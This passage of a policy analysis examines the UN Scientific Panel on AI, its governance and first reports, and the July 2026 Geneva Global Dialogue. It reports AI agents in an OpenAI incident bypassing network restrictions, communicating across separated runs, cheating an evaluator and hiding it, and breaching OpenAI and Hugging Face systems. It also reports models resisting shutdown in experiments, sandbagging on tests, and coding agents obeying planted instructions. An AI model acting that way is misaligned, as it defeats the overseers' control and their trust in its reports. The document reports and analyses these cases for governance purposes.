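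The same rule applies to the Co-Chairs, Bengio and Ressa, whom the members elected at their first meeting on 3 March 2026. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Ressa won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021 for her journalism. Ressa's post gives a citizen of a developing country, but not the Philippines itself, an equal part in leading the work. She told the Assembly that the members were committed to no company and "not even to the countries we're from".

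A member who promises to ignore instructions could still be biased by a personal interest, such as owning shares in an AI company. The UN General Assembly therefore required candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members to keep doing so after their appointment. The resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures, and it does not say when a member should withdraw from a discussion.

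Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, note that the Panel's July report contained no declarations of interest by individual members. They compare the Panel with three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports. The IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues, one of whom served on the Advisory Body, want the Panel to publish full declarations and set up a committee with rules on when members must stand aside.

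They reported no evidence that anyone had captured the Panel. But publishing members' financial interests would be especially useful to governments with few experts of their own. A health ministry that wants to rely on a passage about medical chatbots could check whether the people who wrote it had a financial stake in the business. At present, the ministry has to trust that someone in the UN has checked.

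### Donors, staff and working rules

The Panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which was financed by the founder of eBay. The July report acknowledges their financial and in-kind contributions, without which the Panel could not have done its work. Tucker and colleagues observe that the report gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate cash from in-kind help. Listing only the donors' names does the minimum needed to meet the resolution's transparency rule.

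No developing country is on the list, and Tucker and colleagues find it awkward that a body that warns about the concentration of AI in rich countries depends on three of them for money. This may be less of a problem for its work on the safety of frontier models, because none of the three governments has a frontier developer in its jurisdiction, so their interests there are closer to Kenya's than to those of the United States. But on technology transfer or the cost of computing power, the three might prefer a gentler report than the G77 would. Tucker and colleagues suggest pooling contributions so that no donor funds a particular piece of work.

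Amandeep Singh Gill, the head of the UN's digital office, coordinates the secretariat. The July report names 21 people, including Gill. Nine are from the digital office and handle coordination, fundraising and communications. Nine rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN, including three from UNESCO and two from the ITU. The remaining three, from the United Nations University, helped with drafting and editing. They answer to the Panel on the content of its reports and to the university only on administrative matters. The UN says it does not review or approve the Panel's findings.

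The digital office shares the secretariat role. It helped to review the candidates and now coordinates support and raises money for the Panel's members, while also pursuing its own AI policies. Tucker and colleagues want the office clearly separated from the scientific work. The editors' separate reporting line partly achieves this.

The scientists wrote their own working procedures, which Bengio described to the Assembly in June 2026, according to the United Nations transcript. They agreed on seven themes, including economics, human rights and the science of AI, and each ranked the working groups they wanted to join. A volunteer in each group kept it on schedule but had no more say than the others. All members could attend any group's meetings and read its drafts. After a three-day meeting in Madrid in April, members added a smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each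 working group, to make urgent decisions.

This open arrangement among the 40 members lets a member from Uganda comment as freely on the economics chapter as on the farming chapter. Outsiders know less about it. At the February vote, Britain asked the Panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the rules. The July report describes its content as a "broad consensus" that no member need endorse in full, but Tucker and colleagues could not find out how the Panel decides what to write when there is no consensus.

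The lack of a published rule on minority views could matter most to developing countries. Ressa told the Assembly that consensus pulls a text towards the centre, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence. Requiring that evidence is good scientific practice, but researchers have published far less about AI in Burkina Faso than about AI in Britain. A member who raises a harm seen mainly in Burkina Faso will therefore have fewer studies to cite and may find it harder to keep the point in the text. A published rule would let readers see the point even without consensus.

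### Can an expert speak for a region?

Governments disagreed from the start about the role of the Panel's 40 members. The G77 wanted a "representative" Panel. China asked for it to reflect the experiences and needs of countries in different regions, and Iran said that the voice of developing countries "must be heard". The European Union stressed that members serve in their personal capacity and called their independence essential to the Panel's legitimacy. The resolution includes both ideas, since it provides for geographic representation but has members serve as individuals.

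One reason to expect experts to raise their region's concerns is that they know the region. Vukosi Marivate, who teaches in Pretoria, co-founded Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages. Leslie Teo leads the development of a language model for Southeast Asia. People like them are more likely than a specialist in Toronto to notice that a safety test exists only in English, and they know whom to ask for evidence. The Panel's report cites a mistranslation into Tigrinya and a mobile-money scam in East Africa. No published record shows who suggested these examples, but a panel drawn only from rich countries could easily have missed them.

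Members' expertise often has little to do with where they are from, however. Dieng works on AI in the natural sciences, and Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis on how people interact with computers and data. Mennatallah El-Assady, an Egyptian who works in Zürich, emphasised keeping humans central to decisions when describing the Panel's aims in NE Herald's *Putting humans at the centre*. That is as much a concern in Switzerland as in Egypt. There is nothing wrong with this, since the UN asked for outstanding scientists and it would be patronising to expect a Senegalese physicist to talk mainly about Senegal.

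Ressa said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part of the drafting and that members found it "remarkably easy" to agree across them on most issues. Her account supports the European position that evidence can be assessed without regard to nationality. It also suggests that adding members from developing countries might change the Panel's conclusions less than their governments hope, although it could still change which questions the Panel asks.

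A seat on the Panel does not substitute for a state's own voice. A government can instruct its ambassador, demand a report and send a replacement, but it can do none of this with a Panel member, whose term runs to February 2029. Moreover, 156 of the UN's 193 members, about four-fifths, have no citizen on the Panel, so they would be unrepresented if representation depended on having one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a council of states, and the G77 wanted a plenary. Neither exists, so developing countries have tended to ask the scientists to do a political job as well.

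Joyce Nakatumba Nabende, who heads the AI centre at Makerere University in Kampala, sits on the Panel. A Ugandan official worried about chatbots giving farmers bad advice could call her, and the call might well lead to a better paragraph in the next report, though she is free to ignore it. Officials in Malawi and Nepal have no compatriot on the Panel to call.

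## The Panel's first report and its access to evidence, July 2026

The Panel's preliminary report was available to all governments on 1 July 2026, including those without a citizen on the Panel. The members had written it in about three months and held more than 60 online meetings. They warned that the companies building frontier AI know far more about it than anyone else. The Panel is at the same disadvantage because it relies on what those companies and outside researchers publish.

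### What only the developers know

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes an "information asymmetry" between companies and society. Developers can see how they trained a model and how it behaved before release, while outsiders mostly can't. Developers also largely design the safety tests for their own products. Some laws now require disclosures, but government experts mainly receive the test results that developers choose to share. AI has no equivalent of the standardised, independent assessment that medicines and aircraft go through, so the Panel concludes that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

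Leading developers have begun to restrict models they consider too dangerous, but each company sets its own threshold, and no outside body verifies whether a model has crossed it.

Better access would solve only part of the problem, because the tests are unreliable too. A model may have memorised the answers during training, or it may detect that it is being tested and score lower than it could. A regulator in Ghana who reads that a model failed a company's test of dangerous biological knowledge can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or withheld it. Researchers are developing programs that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it is being honest, but outsiders can use them on a closed model only if the developer gives them access to that activity.

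### Access to AI and influence over it

The Panel argues that the AI divide is about more than access to AI tools. Countries also need computing power, skilled people and officials who can understand and regulate the technology. A government can have wide access to AI tools and still employ nobody who can judge whether a new version is safe. Countries without their own infrastructure or testing capacity risk losing the chance to shape international standards.

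Most states depend on AI systems that, in the Panel's words, they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context". Rich countries have this problem too, though Germany can hire people to solve it more easily than Malawi can.

The possible responses the Panel lists include national and regional AI safety institutes and secondments of technical experts to regulators. A regional institute would probably suit small states best, since ten Caribbean governments would struggle to staff a testing team each.

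### The evidence dilemma and loss of control

Policymakers need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but it may arrive too late for them to act on it. The Panel calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI agents, for example, are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. A government that restricts them on the basis of early warnings may give up useful services to avoid a danger that never materialises, but if it waits for proof, it may not act until an agent has shut down the electricity grid.

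The dilemma is most serious for the gravest risks. The Panel warns that AI's abilities are improving faster than the methods for managing its risks, and that this gap may lead to catastrophe. For example, unskilled people could use AI to carry out cyberattacks or misuse biotechnology, or people could lose control of AI systems. According to the Panel, people lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous AI, and scientists can't guarantee that agents will obey their instructions. The Panel does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

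The July report's evidence for these warnings is uneven. The Panel points to laboratory experiments in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. But the report's main paragraph on loss of control cites no source. A later passage on the lack of reliable control methods cites a theoretical paper from 2015, which can't show what methods exist in 2026. On chemical and biological attacks, the Panel says AI is lowering the expertise required but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

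### The OpenAI incident and the first thematic brief

Stronger evidence came from an incident that had begun before the report appeared. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, examines AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing for cybersecurity work. According to the brief, between May and July, with no human directing the individual steps, these agents bypassed network restrictions and communicated across runs that should have stayed separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and data sets.

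The brief defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably steer, limit or shut down an autonomous AI system. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Bengio said that three conditions had combined "in a real system, not a laboratory": a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Panel found that stopping the agents involved did not show that people could control more capable ones. It also noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. A country with no AI developers may see almost none, so it has much to gain from a shared incident-reporting system.

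The July report's list of likely topics included the environment and child safety but not the brief's subject. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) questions the choice of case. It also objects that the Panel treated the breach mainly as a failure of alignment (the match between a system's goals and human intentions) and neglected corporate oversight and liability. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) makes a related complaint about the July report, whose definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it.

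The critics are partly right, since the Panel acknowledged that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked", but it considered the effects of current training methods a graver concern. The two problems need different remedies, because a court could hold a company liable for careless network security, whereas getting agents to adopt the right goals reliably is an unsolved research problem. A risk-bearing state would struggle with both, since its courts may have little power over a developer with no office or assets in the country.

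The brief did find readers in at least one country without a frontier developer. Twelve days after its release, Lebanon's National Human Rights Commission published *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026), a long article about the Panel's warning. Lebanese officials can use the article to decide what to ask about the agents they buy, though it can't make OpenAI change its practices.

### What the Panel can do with evidence

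Under resolution 79/325, the Panel works only from existing research. Its members can consult outside experts, and they plan to do so more widely for later reports. The members agree on the text of the annual report, which then goes to the Dialogue.

The resolution does not explicitly give the Panel the power to test models, inspect developers' records or make companies answer questions. Developers can choose whether to share unpublished results with the Panel.

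The Panel's brief on the OpenAI incident illustrates this dependence. In late July, executives elsewhere in the AI industry were still demanding details of the incident, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions about it, according to Fortune (2026). The company promised a technical report but gave no date. The Panel's brief, published two months later, drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research, and an independent investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The Panel had an outside check on the companies' accounts only because METR had investigated.

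The Panel must also avoid prescribing policy. Its brief describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage dangerous systems, and leaves governments to choose among these approaches. Two days after the brief's release, Bengio called at the Security Council for frontier AI to be licensed (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The Panel could hardly have made the same demand in a brief. But the line between describing policy and prescribing it is blurry, since the July report states that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems".

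This restraint makes it harder for a government to dismiss the Panel's findings as advocacy. But it also leaves a ministry with few experts to work out policy for itself, with little help from existing research. The Panel counted more than 40 types of instruments for governing AI, from binding laws to voluntary codes, and found little evidence of how well they work in practice.

### A ministry asks about a new model

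When a company releases a new model, the communications ministry of a small island state may want to know whether the model will help attackers break into the computers that run the country's hospital and port.

The ministry might begin with the Panel's July report, which shows how much AI has sped up the search for software flaws, a search attackers can also conduct. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The report also gives the ministry reason to be careful with its own AI tools. When attackers planted hidden instructions in documentation or code, popular coding agents obeyed and ran harmful commands up to 84% of the time.

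But the report can't cover a model released after its publication. Even its account of the April 2026 discoveries relies on Mozilla and Anthropic, the American company that built the model involved. The Panel says it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", so the island's ambassador could ask for a brief on the new model. The Panel would decide whether to write one, and the answer might take months.

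The developer knows much more. It has probably tested the model's hacking skills and may have published a summary of the results and safeguards. The ministry could not tell what the summary left out, or whether a patient attacker could get around the safeguards. It could write to the developer, but as a small customer it would have little leverage.

The ministry might learn more by trying the model. If the model is on general sale, a security firm could test it on copies of the hospital's old software, which the developer has probably never examined. But developers may restrict access to their most capable hacking models, as they did in April 2026, and the island might then be unable to test the model it is worried about.

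The ministry could also consult the national AI safety institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests frontier models, sometimes before release and with the developer's agreement. A published evaluation would give the ministry a second opinion from specialists who had used the model. But the institutes work for their own governments, choose which models to examine and may keep sensitive findings private. The island has no right to see unpublished results, although it could try to second an official to an institute.

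After all this, the ministry might know that the model is better at hacking than its predecessor, but not how much it would help a criminal gang against the port. The hospital should install security updates and keep offline backups whatever the answer. The ministry needs better evidence for more consequential choices, such as whether to ban the model or back an international licensing system. The Panel can independently assess the published evidence, but it can't fill the gaps.

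### Bengio's other report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit in 2023. Its second edition came out in February 2026, five months before the Panel's report. More than 100 experts contributed, and nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations sat on its advisory panel (PR Newswire, 2026). Like the Panel's report, it synthesises existing evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations, according to *International AI safety report 2026* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

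| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | Panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Writers | More than 100 experts | 40 members |
| Countries involved | Nominees from over 30 countries and organisations on an advisory panel | Members of 37 nationalities, appointed by the Assembly |
| Subject | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI |
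| Meeting it informed | New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Geneva Dialogue, July 2026 |

The Panel's July report adds little new evidence on the safety of frontier models. It cites the Safety Report for two of its most important points, the dependence on developers' goodwill and the evidence dilemma. A ministry that finds the same warning in both reports should therefore not treat them as independent confirmations. The Panel also does not involve people from many more countries than the Safety Report does.

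The Panel covers subjects that matter more in poorer countries, such as farming, health care in African languages and the conditions under which AI tools bring benefits. All 193 UN members can question its Co-Chairs and propose subjects for it to study, while a state with no nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel has no comparable way to question or propose subjects for that report. Diplomats can also cite the Panel in UN negotiations as a source that the General Assembly created.

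### Does spreading AI strengthen the companies that build it?

The Panel warns that a few companies and countries control frontier AI, but it also describes how AI could improve health, education and farming around the world. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that these positions conflict, because spreading AI requires investment in data centres, skills and computing power, much of it from the private sector. As countries adopt more AI on these terms, they become more dependent on the companies that already dominate the market.

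Local ownership doesn't necessarily prevent this. In McNeil's example, domestic firms build a country's data centres but fill them with NVIDIA chips and rely on Microsoft or Amazon cloud services and OpenAI's models. The proposed global fund could have the same effect if technology companies contribute computing time, models and training. McNeil credits the Panel with confronting economic power more directly than earlier UN bodies did, but criticises it for treating exclusion from the AI economy as the problem and recommending no reforms that would redistribute control.

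Governments are partly responsible for that omission because they barred the Panel from prescribing policy. The Panel gave a better reply in its second thematic brief, on building AI capacity, published in November 2026. In Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the Panel says that countries can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build their own. It finds that a country can adapt a language model at modest cost using an open model, rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. Data is the most reusable investment but currently attracts the least money.

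Investment of this kind can reduce dependence even as a country uses more AI. The UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, recommends that countries use test questions written with native speakers to check how systems perform in their own languages. If Tanzania's health ministry had a thousand good medical questions in Swahili, it could use them to compare American, Chinese and local models, and to compare them again when a supplier raised its prices. In one example from the July report, a local health assistant in a national app was right in 93% of initial patient assessments, compared with 85% for a comparable foreign system. One comparison proves little, but it shows that the best-known supplier isn't always the best choice.

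This reply doesn't fully answer McNeil. Rented computing power may come from the same large companies, and a developer that releases an open model today can keep the next one closed. The ministry would have more choice among suppliers but no say in what they build next.

Xinhua also reports that the Panel said countries can "sidestep many AI risks" by these routes. This is reasonable for risks from a country's own use of AI, since a tool that only identifies crop diseases can't give a patient dangerous medical advice. But Hugging Face's systems were vulnerable to OpenAI's agents, which Hugging Face had not deployed, and an island that used only small local models would be exposed to the same kind of attack.

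## The first Global Dialogue in Geneva, July 2026

The Panel presented its preliminary report in Geneva on 6 July 2026, at the opening of the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Delegations from 163 countries took part in the two-day meeting. Most of the ministers who spoke wanted help with skills, computing power or money, and few mentioned the dangers of frontier AI. Governments did not negotiate a text, because resolution 79/325 required only a summary by the two Co-Chairs.

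### Preparing the meeting

The president of the General Assembly had appointed two UN ambassadors, Egriselda López of El Salvador, a G77 country, and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, an EU member known for its online public services, as Co-Chairs. Outside groups began submitting views around the time of the New Delhi summit in February, according to *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) by the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, academics and human rights groups. In April, López told reporters that the Dialogue would be a universal forum and should produce tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. By July the organisers had received about 1,500 written submissions. At a press conference on the first day, López said that many governments had been "eager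 to finally have a say", according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

Besides the plenary sessions, the Dialogue had four thematic discussions on subjects the organisers took from the resolution. In May, the Co-Chairs invited governments and others to apply to lead the discussions, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. Each discussion had one co-chair from a government and one from outside government.

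| Discussion | Government co-chair | Other co-chair |
|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and cultural effects of AI | Gabon | Yellow.ai, a software company |
| AI divides | Senegal | DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Costa Rica | Partnership on AI, a non-profit group |
| Human rights | Spain | Lawyers Hub, an African legal technology group |

Three of the four governments belong to the G77, including Costa Rica, whose technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, opened the safety discussion by proposing "minimal viable interoperability", according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Interoperability means that countries keep their own AI rules but can use one another's evidence. Bogantes wanted governments to make progress before the 2027 Dialogue on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident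 reports and ways to test models in many languages. Later, they might recognise one another's audits. If Brazil had tested a medical chatbot in Portuguese, for example, Mozambique could use much of that work.

Even the first step would be hard. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, told the same session that the firm had struggled to match the rules of different jurisdictions using AI. Ahmed said that "transparency" means a model must be explainable under an international standard, but under the EU's AI Act it means the supplier must be able to produce logs and other evidence. Japan had more success comparing a G7 code of conduct for AI developers with a framework from Southeast Asia, and its adviser reported far more similarities than gaps.

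### Who came and who got to speak

The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports 163 delegations. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* adds that there were more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. Some accounts give higher numbers, including *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), which reports more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. The higher participant count may include people who registered but did not attend, since a UN official told the opening session that more than 4,000 had registered.

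At least 30 UN members were missing from the meeting, although Guterres told it that "193 nations" were stepping through the door together. The UN's page does not name the absent states, so it is unclear whether they were mostly poor, small or at war. Even if all of them were among the 118 countries on the Advisory Body's list, more than 80 of the 118 must have attended. At the meeting, Bogantes nevertheless repeated the Panel's claim that 118 countries were not meaningfully engaged in the main discussions of AI governance.

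Attending did not guarantee a chance to speak. The programme set aside three and a half hours for government statements: two hours on the first day, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and an hour and a half on the second. At three minutes each, 163 delegations would have needed more than eight hours. Fifty-two countries, about a third of those present, spoke for themselves in these sessions. The Co-Chairs apologised to the rest and asked them to email their statements to be published online. A few, such as Austria, spoke later in the meeting.

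Africa was well represented under this system. Eighteen of the 52 speakers (35%) were African, while African states make up 28% of the UN's members. Sixteen of the eighteen came from states that had joined none of the Advisory Body's seven initiatives, including Chad, Eswatini, Malawi and Somalia. But no island state from the Caribbean or the Pacific spoke in these sessions. Barbados came up only in a panel discussion, when the founder of the data company Amini described digitising millions of the country's government records and keeping them under Barbadian jurisdiction.

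Speaking time depended on a speaker's rank or role, not on their country's power. Heads of state and government, their deputies, and speakers for groups had five minutes, while everyone else had three, and the microphones switched off automatically. According to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the first day's plenary, Uruguay was cut off while presenting the last of the G77's four priorities. The next day, the United States was cut off in the middle of an invitation to other countries, and Malawi was cut off while its minister was introducing two young inventors.

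Delegation size mattered more outside the plenary. On the first afternoon, the discussions of AI divides and of AI's social and economic effects were held at the same time. A delegation of one had to choose between them, although both covered subjects that developing countries had asked the UN to take up. Two other large digital conferences were under way in Geneva that week.

Linda Bonyo of Lawyers Hub, reporting from the human rights discussion, blamed visa refusals for low participation and named two people who had been kept away, including an AI worker. She said that the average African participant had spent €2,500 to attend, compared with €200 for some others, and that half of the discussions on AI governance in the past six months had taken place in Geneva. She gave no source for these figures, but the problem is plausible, since a researcher in Nairobi needs a Swiss visa and a long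 flight, while one in Lyon can take a train. The G77 had asked unsuccessfully for the Dialogue to stay in one place, but that would not have helped if the place had been Geneva.

### The subjects governments raised

The table sorts all 56 statements from the two government sessions by subject, and a statement can count under more than one. Single countries made 52 of them and groups made four: the G77, the EU, a "group of friends" on AI capacity-building, and a new network of training and research centres. The second day's statements are in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

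| Subject | G77 countries and China (36) | Other countries (16) | Groups (4) | All (56) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity and access | 34 | 9 | 3 | 46 |
| Human or citizens' rights | 13 | 10 | 1 | 24 |
| Safety of frontier or autonomous systems | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Binding international rules | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

A statement counts under capacity and access if the speaker described gaps between countries in skills, computing power, data, infrastructure or money, or proposed international action on them. General wishes for "AI for all" do not count. The third row covers dangers from the most capable or autonomous systems and measures aimed at them. The last row covers calls for a treaty, a global agreement or enforceable international rules, including early work towards one.

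Some classifications are debatable. Thailand, for example, asked whether countries could embrace AI "while remaining in control", but its minister then named fragmented rules as the greatest risk, so it is not in the third row. Speakers who were cut off may also have covered more in their written statements. But a few such cases would not close the gap between 46 statements and nine.

### What developing countries wanted

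The G77 had four priorities: making capacity-building a permanent part of international cooperation, getting governments to put the Secretary-General's financing options into practice, ensuring that the Dialogue led to action as well as an exchange of views, and having UN bodies work together more coherently. Uruguay's representative said the next divide would be less about access to technology than about the capacity to shape and govern it.

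Ministers explained why this came first. Kenya's minister said that countries in the global South could remain consumers of technology "while bearing risks and harms they did not create". Malawi's minister described an impossible choice between accepting unacceptable risks and being left behind, because governing AI well itself requires computing power, experts and reliable electricity. Indonesia's minister summed up the country's position as "capacity before compliance".

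Indonesia's slogan has a good argument behind it. If a global rule required every hospital to audit its AI tools, a hospital in Jakarta might find an auditor, while one in a remote district would have to break the rule or stop using the tools. But governments could also use the slogan to justify delaying protection. A government that waits for full capacity before setting any rules leaves its citizens exposed, and simple rules, such as requiring suppliers to report serious faults, don't require advanced computing.

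Several countries made more specific requests. Pakistan and Zimbabwe supported the proposed global fund for AI. Lesotho wanted a framework for organising the scattered records of African governments so that AI systems could use them. Guatemala asked for AI that works in Indigenous languages, and Chile asked for a multilateral network of sandboxes, where regulators let companies test AI under supervision. Senegal supported the network of capacity centres that the Secretary-General had proposed in 2025. Guterres said that more than 20 governments had nominated centres for the network.

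A few developing countries asked for information directly relevant to safety. Cambodia wanted governments to exchange information about emerging AI capabilities and cooperate on monitoring incidents, so that a failure in one country could serve as a warning to others. Zambia, speaking for the group of friends, asked states to share tools for assessing risk and data from safety tests. If this included test data from American and Chinese developers, Zambian regulators would learn far more than they can from companies' published summaries. The request covered AI in general, however, and Zambia did not say who should share what.

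The same statement called for developers to obey the laws of each country where people use their technology, which would help any state trying to regulate a foreign supplier. It also opposed "unilateral economic measures" and defended global supply chains. These points match the complaints about American export controls made by China, which promotes the group. For a country like Zambia, speaking alongside China adds weight to a request for data centres, but it can also draw the country into a dispute between China and the United States over chips, which Zambia does not make.

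### Who raised catastrophic risk

Scientists, UN officials and one campaigner spoke far more directly about the gravest risks than governments did. Bengio repeated the Panel's warnings about weak control and unreliable safety tests. He called the current path "seriously dangerous" and said most of the world was watching without taking part. Guterres warned that institutions built for machines that follow commands were not ready for "machines that decide", and called for common safety baselines for frontier systems.

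Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, gave the most detailed warning in a panel on the second day. He described recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI to speed up AI development. This requires giving the systems more autonomy, which makes them more useful but harder to control. According to Tallinn, company leaders said they would like to slow down, but commercial and geopolitical competition prevented it. He argued that international cooperation could relieve that pressure.

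Seven of the 50 speakers from countries other than the United States and China raised the safety of advanced or autonomous systems: those from Eswatini, Georgia, Germany, Lebanon, Singapore, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. Only Georgia's president spoke of "existential risks". Eswatini's prime minister said that AI systems must not "determine their own growth path outside clear human authority", and Lebanon's minister said that no country could fight off "AI models gone wild" alone. Spain warned of cyber and biological risks. Germany announced a national institute that would evaluate advanced systems.

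Georgia and Eswatini were also the only countries in the sample to combine such a warning with a call for binding international rules. Eswatini wanted rules that people could audit, remedies they could use and responsibilities that someone had to bear. The other four calls for binding rules came from Algeria, Bahrain, Luxembourg and Mali. Bahrain was leading early work on a study for a global AI treaty. Luxembourg's main example was military AI, which is outside the Dialogue's mandate. Austria also called for a binding framework, after the government sessions had ended.

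The other governments may have had reasons besides indifference for not discussing catastrophe. Their sessions were officially titled "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all", and a speech about losing control of AI would have fit that topic poorly. Many speakers were ministers of communications, whose daily work is broadband and digital services, and they had three minutes each. The Panel had published its report only five days earlier, and the news about OpenAI's agents broke after the meeting.

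For two days, the states that would suffer from an accident with a frontier model but have no say over its release had the attention of the American and Chinese governments. Very few asked what either government was doing to prevent such an accident. The Maldives came closest to addressing the two governments directly when its minister asked the countries at the frontier to build the technology "as a bridge, not as a wall", but this was a request for access rather than for safety measures.

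### The United States, China and the companies

The United States had boycotted the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, but it sent a representative to Geneva. She said that industry knew the state and direction of AI development intimately and government did not, so voluntary cooperation between the two was the only approach to AI security agile enough. She also offered to spread American AI to partner countries, and described this as an occasion for bilateral diplomacy.

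The American admission supports the Panel's finding that companies know far more than anyone else. If the government with legal power over most frontier developers is poorly informed, Malawi's government is in a much worse position. The remedy, voluntary cooperation between the US government and developers, might make models safer for everyone, but it gives third countries such as Malawi no right to see what was agreed or to object if it is too little.

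China's minister for industry and information technology called the UN the primary channel for global AI governance and said all countries had an equal right to develop AI. China offered training and cooperation to the global South and presented its open models, including DeepSeek's, as a way to cut costs. The minister spoke of balancing safety with development and of reviewing the ethics of technology. He announced no limit on Chinese developers and no plan to let foreign experts examine their unreleased models.

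Both offers would give developing countries more AI but no more say over it, although a government could use the competition between the two to get better terms.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave one of three keynote speeches at the closing plenary; Iceland's president and a civil society representative gave the other two. Smith said that 27% of working-age people in the global North used AI, compared with 15% in the global South, and that the ratio would pass two to one within a year if trends continued. He said governance had failed to keep pace with AI, and named cybersecurity as a growing risk now and biology as a risk in later years.

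Smith did not promise outsiders access to test results or offer to delay any product. His speech was about four times as long as Malawi's statement. Civil society got a slot similar in length to his, so the organisers were not simply favouring business. But a company with an interest in selling AI had more time to define the problem than most of the governments that might buy it.

The scientists on the panels were blunter about AI products. Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher who had served on the Advisory Body, said his team had turned about ten ethical principles into 90 detailed points and questioned language models on them. The models scored 98% when the team asked each question one way, but only 58% when it asked each question a hundred different ways. This suggests that a model can pass an ethics test without behaving consistently. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the AI evaluation group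 Humane Intelligence, proposed that governments refuse to buy AI unless independent evaluators have checked that it meets standards. A risk-bearing state could adopt that rule for its own purchases without outside approval.

### The Co-Chairs' summary

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas of "emerging convergence" from the summary that the Co-Chairs, López and Tammsaar, published in September. The first was agreement that AI holds great promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access. The second was that gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist, and that closing them requires investment and cooperation. The third was human rights, particularly the protection of children. The fourth was that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and that the UN offers a "distinctive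 convening platform".

The summary has no legal force. It records what two ambassadors heard, and governments did not negotiate it or vote on it, so a country can say it never agreed to a sentence it dislikes. But no country could veto the text, and diplomats can now cite it as evidence that governments broadly share a view.

Its contents reflect the topics governments raised. Capacity, the subject of 46 of the 56 statements, takes up most of the first two areas, and rights take up the third. The wording "capacity, not access alone" closely resembles the arguments the G77 made in the plenary and the Panel made in its report, which is a modest success in setting the agenda. But the four areas contain no sum of money, deadline or mention of the proposed global fund.

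The four areas of convergence omit frontier AI, loss of control and the testing of models before release. They also omit the words "safe" and "safety", even though safety was the subject of one of the four thematic discussions. Bogantes had reported back from that discussion with calls for shared evaluation methods, incident reporting and clear responsibility for autonomous agents. Only the general aim of "interoperable approaches" remains in the areas of convergence.

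The simplest explanation is that the Co-Chairs were looking for common ground, and too few governments had spoken about frontier systems for there to be any on that subject. The United States would probably have resisted stronger language, but there is no sign that it needed to. Risk-bearing states that want the next summary to cover safety could start by raising it in their own statements.

### Did states have equal standing?

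Zimbabwe's minister said that every nation had "an equal seat at the table". Formally, this was largely true, since any UN member could attend, the American and Somali speakers had three minutes each, and a small country's ambassador chaired the meeting. The limited-membership groups that the Advisory Body studied had offered most UN members nothing comparable. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls the Dialogue the first dedicated meeting on AI governance to bring together all UN members.

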